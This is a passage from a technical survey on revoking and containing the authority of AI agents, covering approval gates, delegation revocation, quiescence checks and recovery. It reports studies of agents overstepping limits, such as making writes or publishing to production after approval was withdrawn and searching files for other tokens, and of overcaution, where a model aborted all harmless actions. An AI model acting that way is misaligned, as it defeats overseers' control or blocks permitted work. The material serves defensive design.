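- Cancellation or timeout: once the caller has learned that a run has stopped, nothing more from that run takes effect.

None of the six frameworks met the whole contract.

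| Control | Frameworks that failed | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and rejection | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK | CrewAI asks for review only after an action, so it has no such pause to test. |
| Resumption | LangGraph, LangGraph.js | Three others kept a record of finished work and did not repeat it. Khan did not test CrewAI. |
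| Cancellation | All six, in at least one set-up | Several frameworks stopped cleanly when they could interrupt the tool. |
| Timeout | LangGraph, LangGraph.js, Microsoft Agent Framework | OpenAI's framework refused to set a timeout on a tool it could not interrupt. CrewAI reported the timeout only after the action had taken effect. |

The approval failures are the most serious, because the pause did not stop every action in the run. An action could take effect while a person was still deciding, too late for a rejection to prevent it. Repeating an action such as a payment is dangerous unless the service recognises duplicates.

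Khan largely accepts that framework developers never promised such a contract, and describes the failures as a mismatch between what the controls do and what their names and documentation lead people to expect. According to LangGraph's documentation, for example, a developer can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input". An employee who clicks "reject" on a refund will reasonably assume that the refund has not happened.

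It is less clear how often these failures cause harm. Khan found 13 public reports of related problems, including runs that started again from the beginning and cancelled work that carried on. Five concerned approval pauses, but none described an action taking effect while someone was deciding. Khan regards the approval failure as latent in everyday use because current models' usual behavior mostly avoids it. That behavior could change with the next model, so it is a poor substitute for a working control. The results also apply to particular versions from mid-2026, and some developers were already working on fixes.

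#### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that has to release each action before a tool performs it. It works like this:

1. The tool submits the action with the identifier of the run and a key that stays the same if the framework repeats the action.
2. The gate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run or rejected the action, or if the gate has already released it once.
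3. If the action needs approval, the gate holds it until an authenticated decision arrives.
4. Otherwise the gate releases it, and only then does the tool act.

The agent framework may still fail to track work that is running after a cancellation, but the authorization gate refuses any action this work attempts. Only the action submitted to the gate waits, so the agent can keep reading invoices while a payment is on hold. If the tool cannot reach the gate, the tool must not carry out the action.

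SoundGate blocked the failures that Khan had found in all six frameworks. In 1,200 runs with live models, on tasks chosen because they were likely to expose the approval failure, 215 actions took effect during the pause without the gate and none did with it. In 20 ordinary retail tasks, the gate released all 20 legitimate changes and added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each, but 20 tasks are too few to measure a small effect on the agent's success rate. In load tests, the median delay was about 7 to 11 milliseconds when the gate saved each decision to disk before answering, so that the decision could survive a crash.

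Switching to a different kind of engine solves only part of the problem. Khan also tested Temporal, which records each completed step so that a program can continue after a crash. Temporal did not repeat finished actions, but an action could still take effect during an approval pause, and some work continued after a cancellation or timeout. Temporal's documentation contains no guarantee against either behavior.

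The gate cannot take back an action it has already released. Queuing the payment at 10:15 and sending it to the bank are separate effects. If the gate controls only the first, cancelling the run at 10:21 does not stop the payment. The company needs a second check where the payment system releases the batch. Khan describes a similar case with card payments, where a business first reserves the money and later collects it. If someone rejects the collection, the reservation remains until another process removes it.

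### Every effect must pass the check

CommitGate and SoundGate both depend on complete mediation, meaning every route to an effect passes through the check. The idea goes back to a 1972 report on computer security by James Anderson. The credential broker described earlier also depends on complete mediation, because a forgotten key lets the agent bypass the broker.

Khan compares several ways to achieve complete mediation. The simplest is to wrap each tool in code that calls the gate, which took 22 lines in Python. But if a developer forgets to wrap a tool, it acts without permission and nobody gets a warning. Scanning the code for unwrapped tools catches some of these mistakes. A stronger method is to have the operating system block all network connections from the tools except the one to the gate. A forgotten tool then fails the first time someone uses it, which is inconvenient but safe.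 Network rules do not cover actions that go through shared files or memory, so those need separate restrictions.

Software cannot easily confirm that a company has listed every route. In *AID-Guard*, Tong, Dai and Guo (2026) checked all 39 routes and components listed for their own test system, but their prototype cannot discover a route that the list omits. Peng and Wu's guarantee likewise does not cover administrators' scripts or direct changes to the database, unless these follow the same rules as the agents.

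A check made just before an action takes effect has fewer routes to cover. For example, if payments go out in a 17:00 batch, one check on the batch covers payments entered by the agent, an employee or a script. It does not cover payments made directly on the bank's website, so the agent should have no access to that site.

### Services that cannot check and write together

Many outside services don't let a company combine its authorization check with the service's write. Tong and colleagues classify these services by what they offer instead.

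Some services recognise repeated requests by a unique key that the company attaches to each request. If the same request arrives twice, the service returns the first result without acting again. With such a service, AID-Guard makes its last check in the same transaction that records the request as submitted. A revocation before that transaction stops the request. A later revocation prevents further requests but does not cancel the one already sent.

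The connection may also drop after the payment system sends the 4,200 euros at 17:00 but before the bank replies. If the system assumes the payment failed and someone approves a replacement, the supplier may be paid twice. AID-Guard therefore keeps the original approval reserved until the outcome is known. It allows a replacement only when the service confirms that it did not carry out the first request and will refuse that request if it arrives late.

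Tong and colleagues tested this in the test mode of the payment company Stripe. In 30 trials, Stripe cancelled an unfinished payment, refused a later attempt to complete it and accepted one replacement. In 30 more, they sent the instructions to complete and to cancel at the same time, and each time Stripe cancelled the payment and took no money. That is too few trials to show that Stripe would always cancel, but either outcome would have been safe as long as Stripe settled on one and reported it correctly.

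Other services do not recognise repeated requests or take part in transactions. AID-Guard can still send them a request, but if the reply is lost, it does not try again or permit a replacement, and a person has to find out what happened. Peng and Wu argue that a company should either not deploy an agent with such a service, if it needs the full guarantee, or state openly that the guarantee is weaker. They also outline a compromise in which the system reserves the budget, records what it is about to do, sends the request and settles the reservation once it knows the result. Nobody has yet built or tested this for MasuGate.

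The company can still keep the gap short by holding actions on its own side for as long as possible. It can keep outgoing emails in its own outbox and check the agent's authority just before handing each one to the mail provider. It can likewise keep payments in its payment system until the last check at 17:00. Once the bank has the batch, revocation in the company's own systems has no effect, and the company can only ask the bank to stop or return a payment.

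## Revoking authority passed to sub-agents and queued work

By 10:21, the accounts-payable agent has handed documents to its sub-agent, which also acts on the agent's authority, and both may have left jobs waiting in other systems. Stopping the agent's process does not stop any of this work. A check at the commit point helps only if the payment system can identify whose authority a late request relies on.

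### How authority spreads

In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) call anything that can keep, pass on or use authority a "carrier". The accounts-payable agent could easily have created five kinds of carrier by 10:21.

| Carrier | Example | How it can outlast the revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent | The document checker | It runs separately and has its own credentials. |
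| Exchanged token | The token the agent obtained for the payment server | Revoking the original token may not cancel it. |
| Scheduled job | A retry of unmatched invoices at 14:00 | The scheduler starts it without the agent. |
| Callback (a message another system sends when it finishes) | An outside scanning service reports that a document is ready | The report arrives later and may set off a payment. |
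| Reservation | Budget held for a payment that awaits approval | A later step may turn it into a payment without checking a token. |

Zhu and Wang describe a case in which a remote worker can still turn a reservation into a payment after cancellation appears to have succeeded. The controller has received a positive reply to its cancellation request, revoked the first token and detected that the local process exited, but the worker can still use a message from the agent that a queue had already accepted.

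### Attenuation

Attenuation is the rule that a delegate never holds more authority than its delegator. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, define it separately for each component of authority:

(*q*, *b*, *u*) ⊑ (*q*′, *b*′, *u*′) when *q* ⪯ *q*′, *b* ≤ *b*′ and *u* ≤ *u*′

The delegate's authority is on the left and the delegator's is on the right. *q* is the set of permitted actions, *b* is the remaining budget, and *u* is the number of programs that may hold a permission at once. The document checker easily satisfies the rule, since it can read one document and has no payment budget.

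If the rule is applied to each delegate separately, the delegates can together exceed the delegator's authority. Suppose the agent may still pay out 50,000 euros today and starts two delegates, each with a budget of 50,000. Each budget satisfies the rule, but together the delegates can pay out 100,000. Zhu and Wang therefore add up the delegates' budgets and compare the total with what the delegator has left.

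Attenuation also does not determine how long a delegate's authority lasts. The document checker's permission can be very narrow and still work after the agent that granted it has lost all of its own permissions.

### Cutting one link or everything below it

Cascading revocation withdraws authority from a delegate and every program below it in the delegation chain. Single-link revocation withdraws one delegation, after which the system checks which programs have no authority left. The two methods give the same result when every program has one delegator, but not when departments share a program.

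Suppose the purchasing department's agent also uses the document checker to compare delivery notes with contracts. The checker passes hard-to-read pages to a scanning agent at another company. At 10:21 the security team withdraws the accounts-payable agent's authority. A cascade stops the checker and the scanning agent too, so purchasing loses the service even though nobody had reason to suspect it.

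Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a precise rule for such cases. A program keeps its authority while at least one unbroken chain of delegations connects it to a trusted starting point, here the company. If *G* is the network of delegations and *e* is the withdrawn link, the programs that should lose their authority are

*T*(*e*) = reach(*G*) \ reach(*G* without *e*)

where reach means every program that some chain connects to the company, and the backslash means "except". In the shared case, only the accounts-payable agent is in this set. The table compares the rule with two kinds of cascade.

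| Method | If purchasing also uses the checker | If only accounts payable uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Single-link revocation | Stops the accounts-payable agent, which is correct | Stops the agent, the checker and the scanning agent, which is correct |
| Full cascade | Also stops the checker and the scanning agent, which is too much | Stops all three, which is correct |
| Cascade within the company's own systems | Also stops the checker, which is too much | Misses the scanning agent |

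Cascading revocation is often limited to one company, because an administrator can usually revoke access only in systems the company controls. Revocation can therefore interrupt legitimate work inside the company while leaving an outside agent running.

#### What the VERA tests found

Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each, and recorded who delegated to whom. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several delegators. They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation link. A full cascade revoked exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them, and a cascade limited to one organisation did so in 49.0%. The limited cascade missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the effects should have crossed an organisational boundary.

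In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent still had another valid delegator. VERA preserved the agent every time, and the full cascade never did. Because VERA's rule also defined the right answer, the useful evidence is the cascades' errors, but how often they occurred depends on workflows that the researchers designed. Some outside evidence suggests that sharing is common. Liu and colleagues extracted 47 workflow graphs from other developers' LangGraph applications, and 31 of them contained an agent with more than one incoming link.

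When a company withdraws several links at once, the system must calculate their combined effect. If the security team withdraws both departments' authority, the checker has no chain left and should stop. But a system that calculates each withdrawal separately will treat the other department's authority as still valid both times and leave the checker running. In randomly generated networks, combining separate calculations missed at least one agent in about 21% of the batches tested. A company is most likely to withdraw many links together during a serious incident, when such a mistake would do the most harm.

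Another company has to be able to check the result without seeing the whole network, so VERA gives it signed evidence. For each agent that keeps its authority, the evidence contains one complete chain of valid links. For each agent that loses its authority, the evidence contains a signed list of all its incoming links, so nobody can make a live agent look disconnected by leaving out a link. The verifier rejected all 260 attempts to do this in the LangGraph replays. Checking a network of 2,000 agents took about half a second, and a company does this when a revocation arrives, not on every tool call.

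Under VERA's rule, authority from any one delegator is enough. A payment that needs authority from both departments should stop if it loses either one, so it needs a different formula. The rule is also wrong for a checker that an attacker has taken over, because the company must stop that checker no matter how many departments authorize it. VERA also determines who should lose access but does not notify them.

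### What a company has to remember

To apply such a rule, a company needs a record of who authorized whom. A list of what each agent may do at present is not enough. Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *ResidualAuth*, show this with two companies whose permissions look identical:

- In the first, the company authorizes agent 1, which authorizes agent 2 to export data.
- In the second, the company has also authorized agent 2 directly.

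In both companies, agent 2 may export data today. If each company then revokes agent 1's authority, agent 2 must stop exporting in the first company but may continue in the second. A system that stored only current permissions would have to treat both cases the same way, so it would get one of them wrong.

Choi and colleagues show that a system can keep the same record for two histories only if every possible future sequence of grants, revocations and uses would be valid after both or after neither. Even with three agents, eight histories can lead to the same current access and still require different records. In each history, the company authorizes the first agent, the first authorizes the second, and the second authorizes the third. Each history may also include any of three direct grants that skip at least one agent (company to second, company to third, and first to third), which gives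 2³ = 8 combinations. These extra grants don't change who has access today, but any of them may determine who keeps it after a revocation.

The system has to store little data by database standards. For one permission and *N* agents, it needs about *N* bits if nobody can revoke anything, and up to about *N*² bits if they can. With 100 agents, that is about 100 bits without revocation and up to about 10,000 bits (1.25 kilobytes) with it. A company could store less by allowing each agent only one delegator, but then purchasing and accounts payable could not both authorize the checker.

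A company must also decide what happens to delegations whose source has lost its authority. Choi and colleagues analyse two rules. Under the persistent rule, these delegations stay on record and work again if the source regains its authority. Under their cascading rule, the system deletes them. Unlike a full cascade, this rule keeps any agent that still has another valid chain. If the 10:21 revocation was a false alarm, the persistent rule is more convenient, because restoring the agent also restores its sub-agent. But if the agent had been hijacked, restoring it would also revive any delegation it made at 10:20, so the cascading rule is safer after a suspected attack.

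#### Why a model's notes are a poor record

Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could answer such questions correctly. Each test was a pair of histories with the same current permissions but opposite correct answers after a revocation, and a model had to get both right. GPT-5.6 answered 30 of 32 pairs correctly when given the full history, but none when given a summary of at most 256 word fragments. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so the model could not have told the histories apart however well it reasoned.

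Models also did worse when they kept their own notes as events arrived than when they had an exact ledger. Across 96 pairs, Qwen3.6 was right on 57 with its notes and 94 with the ledger, and Gemma 4 was right on 61 with its notes and 88 with the ledger. The ledger would have fitted within the space allowed for the notes, so the models did not record the right things or did not use them properly.

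In a separate test, Qwen attempted eight unauthorized actions in each of two set-ups. All eight took effect when the model's own judgment was final, but none did when ordinary code checked each action against a trusted ledger, even though the model's decisions were no better. The accounts-payable agent can therefore keep its own notes about its delegations, but the company should use a ledger that the agent cannot edit to decide whether to allow each action.

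### Cancelling a task is only a request

Even when a company knows which work should stop, it may have no way to force a remote system to stop it. MCP has an extension for long jobs, in which a server answers a tool call with a task identifier and the agent's software can later ask for the result or request cancellation. According to the draft specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server must acknowledge a cancellation request but "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as "working" afterwards, and may end as "completed" if the work finishes before the server stops it.

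The software may also delete its records of the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, and it does not have to check the task's status again. If the accounts-payable agent's software does this, the company may never learn from it that the work continued. A company that relies on cancellation should store the task identifiers and keep checking each task until it reaches a final state.

Agent2Agent (A2A), an open standard for agents from different suppliers to give one another tasks, has the same limitation. Zhu and Wang read its cancellation operation as an attempt to cancel that doesn't guarantee all the underlying work has ended. According to *Method*, Google Cloud's reference page for its version, developers should expect no more updates about a cancelled task "if supported". A lack of updates is weak evidence that the work has stopped, because a task could continue without reporting.

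These protocols can hardly guarantee that a cancellation will prevent a task's effects, because the remote system may already have sent an email or a payment when the cancellation arrives. As with revocation events and the stop controls in agent frameworks, an acknowledgement does not prove that the work has ended.

### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose root-scoped quiescence as a stricter test of whether delegated work has stopped. A root is an original grant from which other authority derives, such as the company's grant to accounts payable. The test is met when that grant can cause no further effects in the systems the company has listed, even if work under other grants continues. This requires each listed system to have a fence, which is a rule at its commit point that refuses every action carrying a retired epoch.

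For the revocation at 10:21, the procedure would work as follows:

1. Retire the epoch. A central ledger moves the accounts-payable grant from epoch 5 to epoch 6, and nobody can delegate under epoch 5 any more. The ledger also fixes the list of systems to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 5.
2. Fence each system. The payment server, the scheduler and the others start refusing epoch 5. They do so at slightly different times, so the payment server might accept one more request before its fence is in place. If it does, it has to issue a signed receipt for that request.
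3. List every carrier. Each system reports the sub-agents, tokens, jobs, callbacks and reservations that depend on epoch 5, and what has become of each.
4. Account for messages in transit. Every message needs exactly one outcome: a named recipient accepted it, a fence refused it, or it expired.
5. Move shared work to its other valid authority, if it has one.
6. Issue a certificate. A separate verifier combines the signed reports and certifies quiescence only if they are complete and consistent.

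Step 4 is necessary because work can remain even when every system truthfully reports that it has none. Suppose the document checker sends a page to the scanning agent and then reports that it has no work left. The scanning agent reports an empty inbox because the page has not yet arrived. Both reports are true, but the page can still set off more work when it arrives. The verifier matches messages by identifier rather than counting them, because a duplicate of one message could hide the loss of another.

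#### Moving shared work

VERA's rule lets the document checker keep running on purchasing's authority, but the checker might then use that authority to finish the accounts-payable work that the security team wanted to stop. Zhu and Wang's system therefore records which authority each piece of work actually uses, along with any others that would be sufficient.

A job that started under accounts payable can continue only if purchasing's current grant covers the same operation on its own. The system then replaces the job's recorded authority with purchasing's grant in a single step, without widening what the job may do. For example, the checker can continue under purchasing's grant if it is examining a delivery note that both departments need, but it must stop if it is examining an invoice that only accounts payable may handle. A job that needs both departments' authority must also stop.

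#### The three verdicts

| Verdict | Meaning | Example at 10:25 |
|---|---|---|
| Quiescent | The reports cover every listed system, and nothing can still act under the old epoch. | All fences are in place, and every job and message has an outcome. |
| Not quiescent | There is evidence of something that can still act, or that acted after a fence. | The retry job for 14:00 is still active under epoch 5. |
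| Indeterminate | Nothing is known to be active, but some evidence is missing or contradictory. | The scanning agent's company has not replied. |

If the verifier knows of an active job, the verdict is "not quiescent" even if a report is missing, because that report could not change the conclusion. An indeterminate verdict never becomes quiescent just because time has passed. This makes the verdicts trustworthy, but a supplier who never replies can prevent a certificate indefinitely. The security team would then have to contain the supplier another way, such as by blocking its network access.

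An action can also still take effect after a valid certificate is issued. Zhu and Wang define an action as committed at the last point where a system decides whether to authorize it. If the payment system made its only check at 10:15, the 4,200 euro payment was already committed. The verifier could then issue a valid certificate at 10:25, with a receipt for the payment, and the money would still leave at 17:00. A security team should therefore read the receipts as well as the verdict.

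### Why a silent service cannot be certified

Some services will always leave the verdict indeterminate. Suppose the accounts-payable agent gave a job to an outside service that does not list its unfinished work and does not accept a fence. Zhu and Wang compare two possible situations:

- The service has stopped the job and kept nothing.
- The service holds a delayed callback that can still use the old authority to cause a payment.

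Until the callback arrives, the company sees the same thing in both situations. An observer who declares the job stopped is wrong in the second situation, while one who never does so fails to recognise that the job has stopped in the first. Deciding at random doesn't help, because the observer would declare the job stopped equally often in both. Waiting helps only if something limits how long the callback can be delayed. Better analysis can't solve the problem, because the observer has no information that distinguishes the two situations.

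The argument matters for A2A because an early version of the standard, Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, describes it as a way for "potentially opaque" agents to work together without access to one another's internal state. This privacy does not in itself rule out a certificate, because a supplier could keep its prompts, models and data secret and still accept a fence or provide a reliable list of unfinished jobs. A company can ask for either in the contract before its agents send the supplier any work.

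The enterprise can also reduce the risk from a supplier that doesn't respond by allowing payments only through the enterprise's own payment system, where a late callback would fail the epoch check. It still wouldn't know what the supplier might do elsewhere, such as forwarding documents already received.

### Tests without a real provider

Zhu and Wang tested their procedure in 17 cases on a local prototype. In the main comparison, a separate worker process prepared an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway:

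- With only a cancellation, the action took effect in both cases.
- When the ledger also retired the epoch but no fence was in place, it took effect in the one case tested.
- With a retired epoch and a fence, the system refused it in both cases.

The fence also held after a restart and against a process that had loaded its data before the revocation. Other cases covered missing reports, shared work and messages in transit. All 17 outcomes matched what the researchers had specified. A separately written checker accepted all 17 records and rejected all 44 records that the researchers had deliberately altered. They had recalculated the checksums after each change, so the checker had to detect that the events themselves made no sense.

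The tests involved no real provider. The "payments" were entries in a local file, and names such as MCP and A2A only labelled types of system. The tests therefore show that the prototype follows its own rules. They do not show whether an existing payment or document service could supply the necessary reports, or how long a certificate would take. Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never issues a false certificate if nine assumptions hold. The most demanding assumption is probably that the company's list includes every system the old authority can reach, which most of the earlier controls also assume.

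Companies can benefit from using only part of the procedure. In the accounts-payable case, retiring the epoch and putting a fence on the payment system would stop most of the harm. The full accounting is more useful when someone needs to state that the work has ended, for instance to an auditor.

### Agents that copy or modify themselves

A revocation can also fail to reach an agent that has changed or multiplied since the company authorized it. Some agents edit their own code, start modified copies or return to an earlier version. In their paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang treat each version as a new generation with its own identity, even if its code matches an earlier version's. A ledger outside the agent's control records each generation's parent, permissions and budget.

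If an agent replaces itself, the ledger blocks the old generation and activates the new one in a single step, so the two can never act at the same time. If an agent splits into several copies, they share what is left of its budget. In one test, an agent had spent 25 of 100 units before it split, so its copies received 75 between them. An agent that returns to an earlier version does not get back what it has spent. One that had used 90 of 100 units could use only 10 more after a change of generation. No generation can approve its own successor, because approval must come from someone whom the proposer does not control.

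Revocation works through ancestry. Each generation *g* carries a set of marks made up of its parent's marks and one of its own:

*A*(*g*) = *A*(parent of *g*) ∪ {*a*(*g*)}

To revoke a generation and all its descendants, the ledger adds that generation's mark to a list of cancelled marks. It then refuses any generation whose set contains a cancelled mark. The company does not have to find every copy first, because a copy that was offline at 10:21 fails the next time it tries anything the ledger controls.

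This is a full cascade, but it avoids the problem of the shared document checker because each generation has only one parent. The design forbids shared authority and does not allow two generations to merge. The prototype also forbids two active copies from holding the same permission. If the accounts-payable agent split in two to get through a busy day, only one copy could queue payments. This restriction makes permissions simple to track but would remove much of the reason for copying the agent.

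Zhu and Wang tested 32 cases, of which the ledger should have allowed 14 and refused 18, and it decided all of them correctly. For comparison, they worked out what simpler rules would do:

- A rule that trusts any session still open would have accepted all 18 violations.
- A rule that requires new approval after any change to the code would have refused all 14 legitimate changes.
- A rule that checks each new generation separately against its parent's limits would have decided 29 cases correctly, but would have missed cases such as two copies that each receive the full budget.

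The researchers also connected the ledger to two public systems that produce modified agents, OurArk and the Darwin Gödel Machine. In each, the ledger allowed an action by the new generation and refused one by the old. The Darwin Gödel Machine test used a single edit that the researchers had written, not the system's usual process of repeated self-improvement.

The ledger controls how much authority a modified agent has, but does not check whether the modification is safe. It detects changes only in the parts of the agent that the company has registered, such as its code, model and memory rules. If an accounts-payable agent learned a bad habit from an email and stored it somewhere unregistered, the ledger would still treat it as the same generation, with the same permissions.

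## What happens to the agent and its unfinished task

When the security team withdraws the accounts-payable agent's access at 10:21, the agent may still be running, with a list of invoices and instructions to pay them. Its next payment request fails, and the language model's output determines what the agent does instead. The company now has a partly finished task and may need to correct some of the completed work.

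### Agents that carry on without authority

Besides testing checks at the commit point, Santos-Grueiro studied how agents behave when they lose authority during a task. In 18 small service tasks, an agent read a record, prepared a change and then wrote it. Its instructions allowed the change only while the approval and the conditions behind it still held. Partway through, the test withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agent either got no signal, got a notice with the result of its preparation step, or had a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how often five models finished the task by making an unauthorized change when the service did not block it.

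| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

Fable has fewer runs because its provider refused many of the requests under a cybersecurity rule that also catches harmless work.

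Without a signal, the agents could not have avoided every failure, because in 22 of the 36 runs none of their tools could reveal the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read or wait tool would have revealed it, but Gemma still finished with an unauthorized change in 13, Qwen in 11, Sonnet in 9 and GPT in 8. Fable did so in 6 of the 11 runs that its provider allowed.

A notice nearly eliminated the problem for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. It helped Gemma and Qwen less, although 12 of Qwen's 15 failures happened because the model sent the write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool made a large difference only for GPT, which used it after the change in 34 of 36 runs. Sonnet used it in 12 and Qwen never did. Companies should send agents a notice rather than rely on them to check their status. Each task ran only once per condition, so the exact rates are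 uncertain, but the difference between sending a notice and sending none is large.

Warnings can also make an agent too cautious. In a separate test, the models had to commit or abort an action and could not check anything further. GPT committed only 4 of the 215 actions flagged with a warning, but it also aborted all 54 harmless, unflagged actions. Sonnet committed none of the flagged actions and 22 of the 54 harmless ones. Qwen, by contrast, committed 207 of the 215 flagged actions.

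### Coding agents that lost permission to publish

Santos-Grueiro also followed agents through longer jobs in OpenHands, an open platform for coding agents. The agents fixed two historical bugs in Requests, a Python library, and then tested, committed and published the code. They could publish to production, the live system, or to staging, a separate place for trial releases. Each target had its own approval. In the main test, the owner silently withdrew the production approval after the agent had read it.

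When the release service checked only that the code and target were unchanged, GPT, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When it also checked the approval, they published to staging instead in 11 of 12 runs, and GPT stopped in the other. None of the agents checked the approval's status before first trying to publish, although their instructions named a command for doing so. The code passed its tests in every run, including the 12 with unauthorized releases.

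Qwen and Gemma published in only 2 of their 32 runs across all conditions. They usually failed before reaching that step, so their results are little evidence of how they respond to a refusal.

The release instructions told the agents to use staging if they lost the production approval. Their move to staging is therefore good evidence that capable models will follow a permitted fallback that someone has named, but weak evidence that they would find a safe one themselves. An agent without a permitted fallback may look for another way in. In Anthropic's account, a coding agent that met a login error began searching files for other tokens.

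It is therefore worth notifying the agent that its authorization has been revoked, but the payment system has to refuse unauthorized payments even if the agent never receives the notice or ignores it. An agent under an attacker's influence is the most likely to ignore the notice, and is also the one the company most needs to stop.

### What to tell the agent

A bare error code doesn't explain why a request failed, so the model may treat a revocation as a network fault and retry, or as a missing permission and request more scopes, as MCP's rules allow. The revocation notice should specify what access the agent has lost, whether it may continue with anything else, and where to leave unfinished work. For the accounts-payable agent, the notice could read: "Payments are suspended for this task. Do not retry or use another tool. Leave the remaining invoices in the finance team's review queue."

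The notice should also distinguish refusals the agent can resolve from those it cannot. An agent that cannot tell the two apart will either give up on work it could finish or keep trying when it should stop. Santos-Grueiro ran each model through 108 changes with a service that refused unauthorized writes. In 42 of them, the agent could properly continue, for example by reading the new version of a record or waiting for another step to finish. GPT recovered in 30 of these, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9. Fable recovered in all 29 that its provider allowed. In the other 66 changes, the owner had withdrawn the authority without a replacement, so the agent could only stop.

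The notice could warn a hijacked agent, which could then act quickly elsewhere. The security team can reduce this risk by blocking the agent at every system before sending the notice, and by leaving out what raised the suspicion. The notice should come from the gateway rather than by email, since an attacker could also send an email. Nothing in the notice should be able to restore access, so that a forged one could delay the invoices but not authorize a payment.

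### Undoing earlier work

Revocation stops an agent's future actions but does not undo past ones. If the agent changed a supplier's bank details at 10:20 and its access was revoked at 10:21, the new details remain in the supplier file.

A database can undo a short job by treating it as one transaction, which either finishes completely or has no effect. This works badly for jobs that take hours, because a long transaction can delay others who need the same records. *POLAR* (2026), a proposal for preventing risky tool calls, credits Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem with an alternative from 1987 called a saga. A saga divides the job into small transactions and pairs each one with a compensating step that reverses its effect.

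Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, give the example of an agent that books a flight and a hotel and then fails to book a car. The user has paid for half a trip, so the agent should cancel the hotel and the flight. Their system, RAC, does this outside the language model:

1. It records every tool call in a permanent log, with the inputs and the result.
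2. If a call fails, it retries when the fault looks temporary, and then looks for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If neither works, it goes through the log in reverse order and runs the compensating step for each completed call. The reverse order matters because later steps may depend on earlier ones.
4. It tells the agent what it has undone.

Perera and colleagues tested this on a task in which the agent books flights for three people and the third booking always fails. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash, RAC left no stray bookings in two of three attempts. An ordinary LangGraph agent failed all three, even with instructions on how to recover. SagaLLM, which has a language model plan the job and its compensating steps beforehand, succeeded in one of three. With GPT-5.4, a stronger model, every system, including RAC, failed all three attempts.

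Three attempts are too few to rank the systems, but they suggest that a better model alone won't make recovery reliable. RAC's weak point here may have been asking a language model which tool reverses which. Developers can instead declare these pairs in advance, in the agent's code or in each tool's MCP description. Perera and colleagues did not try declared pairs on the flight task.

A system can also make too many compensating calls. In a scheduling task where a machine had broken down permanently, SagaLLM made about 34,000 unnecessary ones when it ran without limits. A company should cap automatic reversals just as it caps payments.

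RAC handles faults, so a company would have to change it in three ways to handle revocations. Retrying and looking for another tool make sense after a network error, but after a revocation they are attempts to get around it, so the system should skip step 2. RAC also treats a tool with no known compensating step as having no side effects. A finance department should assume the opposite and have a person check the result. Finally, cancelling a payment requires permission, which the agent no longer has. The company could give a separate recovery program permission only to cancel queued payments and restore earlier supplier records. Returning the agent's old credentials for the cleanup would give a hijacked agent another chance to do harm.

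Some actions can't be fully undone. A company can send a correction after a mistaken email, but the recipient has already read the first message. An approver should therefore find out how to reverse an action before approving it. *POLAR* works out the recovery steps before the action runs, so the approver can inspect them. If it finds none, the action should get a stricter check.

### Keeping the memory without the authority

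By 10:20, the agent has read dozens of emails and matched invoices to purchase orders. This work may still be useful, and starting again would waste it. An agent can instead continue later from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of its state. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores both the agent's context (the text the model is working from) and its surroundings, such as files, to the same checkpoint. It also keeps a memory of earlier attempts so the agent doesn't repeat its mistakes.

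An agent's memories about the state of the world can mislead it after a rollback, because they may no longer be true. For example, it may remember creating a file that the rollback has removed. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns of this problem and criticizes *AgentRewind* for not tracking which memories remain valid.

Businesses often face the reverse problem, because they can rewind the agent but not the systems it shares with other people. Suppose the company restores the agent at 11:00 from a checkpoint made at 10:14. The agent has no record of queuing the 4,200 euro payment at 10:15, but the payment is still in the payment system. If the agent continues, it will queue the payment again. Repeated payments are also a risk when an agent framework resumes a paused run, as Khan found with LangGraph. The payment system can prevent duplicates by refusing a second payment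 for the same supplier and invoice number. A key based on the run would not work here, because restoring the agent starts a new run.

After a suspected attack, the checkpoint must come from before the hostile email, because a later one would put the attacker's text back into the model's context. Going back a few minutes may not be enough if nobody noticed an earlier hostile email, so it is safer to keep only conclusions that ordinary code can verify, such as which invoice matches which purchase order.

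Ding and colleagues recommend asking of each stored item what permits it to influence an action, where it came from, and whether it is evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment to act. When an agent resumes, it can keep "Invoice 311 matches order 87" as evidence and check it again. "The analyst approved this payment" may be a true record of what happened at 10:15, but it should not authorize anything at 11:00. The checkpoint should not contain access tokens, approvals or reservations. The current epoch must also come from the company's ledger, because restoring an old epoch number with the agent would bring back the authority that the team withdrew.

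### Finishing the invoice run

Suppose the agent had 60 invoices to process on the day of the hostile email. The company could deal with them as follows.

| Position at 10:21 | What the company does |
|---|---|
| 12 payments in the queue from before the 10:20 email, including the one for 4,200 euros | Holds them. Staff compare each with its invoice and the supplier file, and approve the correct ones again before 17:00. |
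| 1 payment that the agent queued after the email | Cancels it and processes the invoice again from the start. |
| 1 payment awaiting approval, with budget reserved for it | Withdraws the request and releases the budget. |
| 2 invoices whose documents the sub-agent is checking | Discards the results and repeats the checks. |
| 44 invoices that the agent has not processed | Leaves them for a new run. |

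The agent has also emailed one of the 12 suppliers to promise payment today. Nobody can undo that, but staff can write to the supplier if the payment misses the batch.

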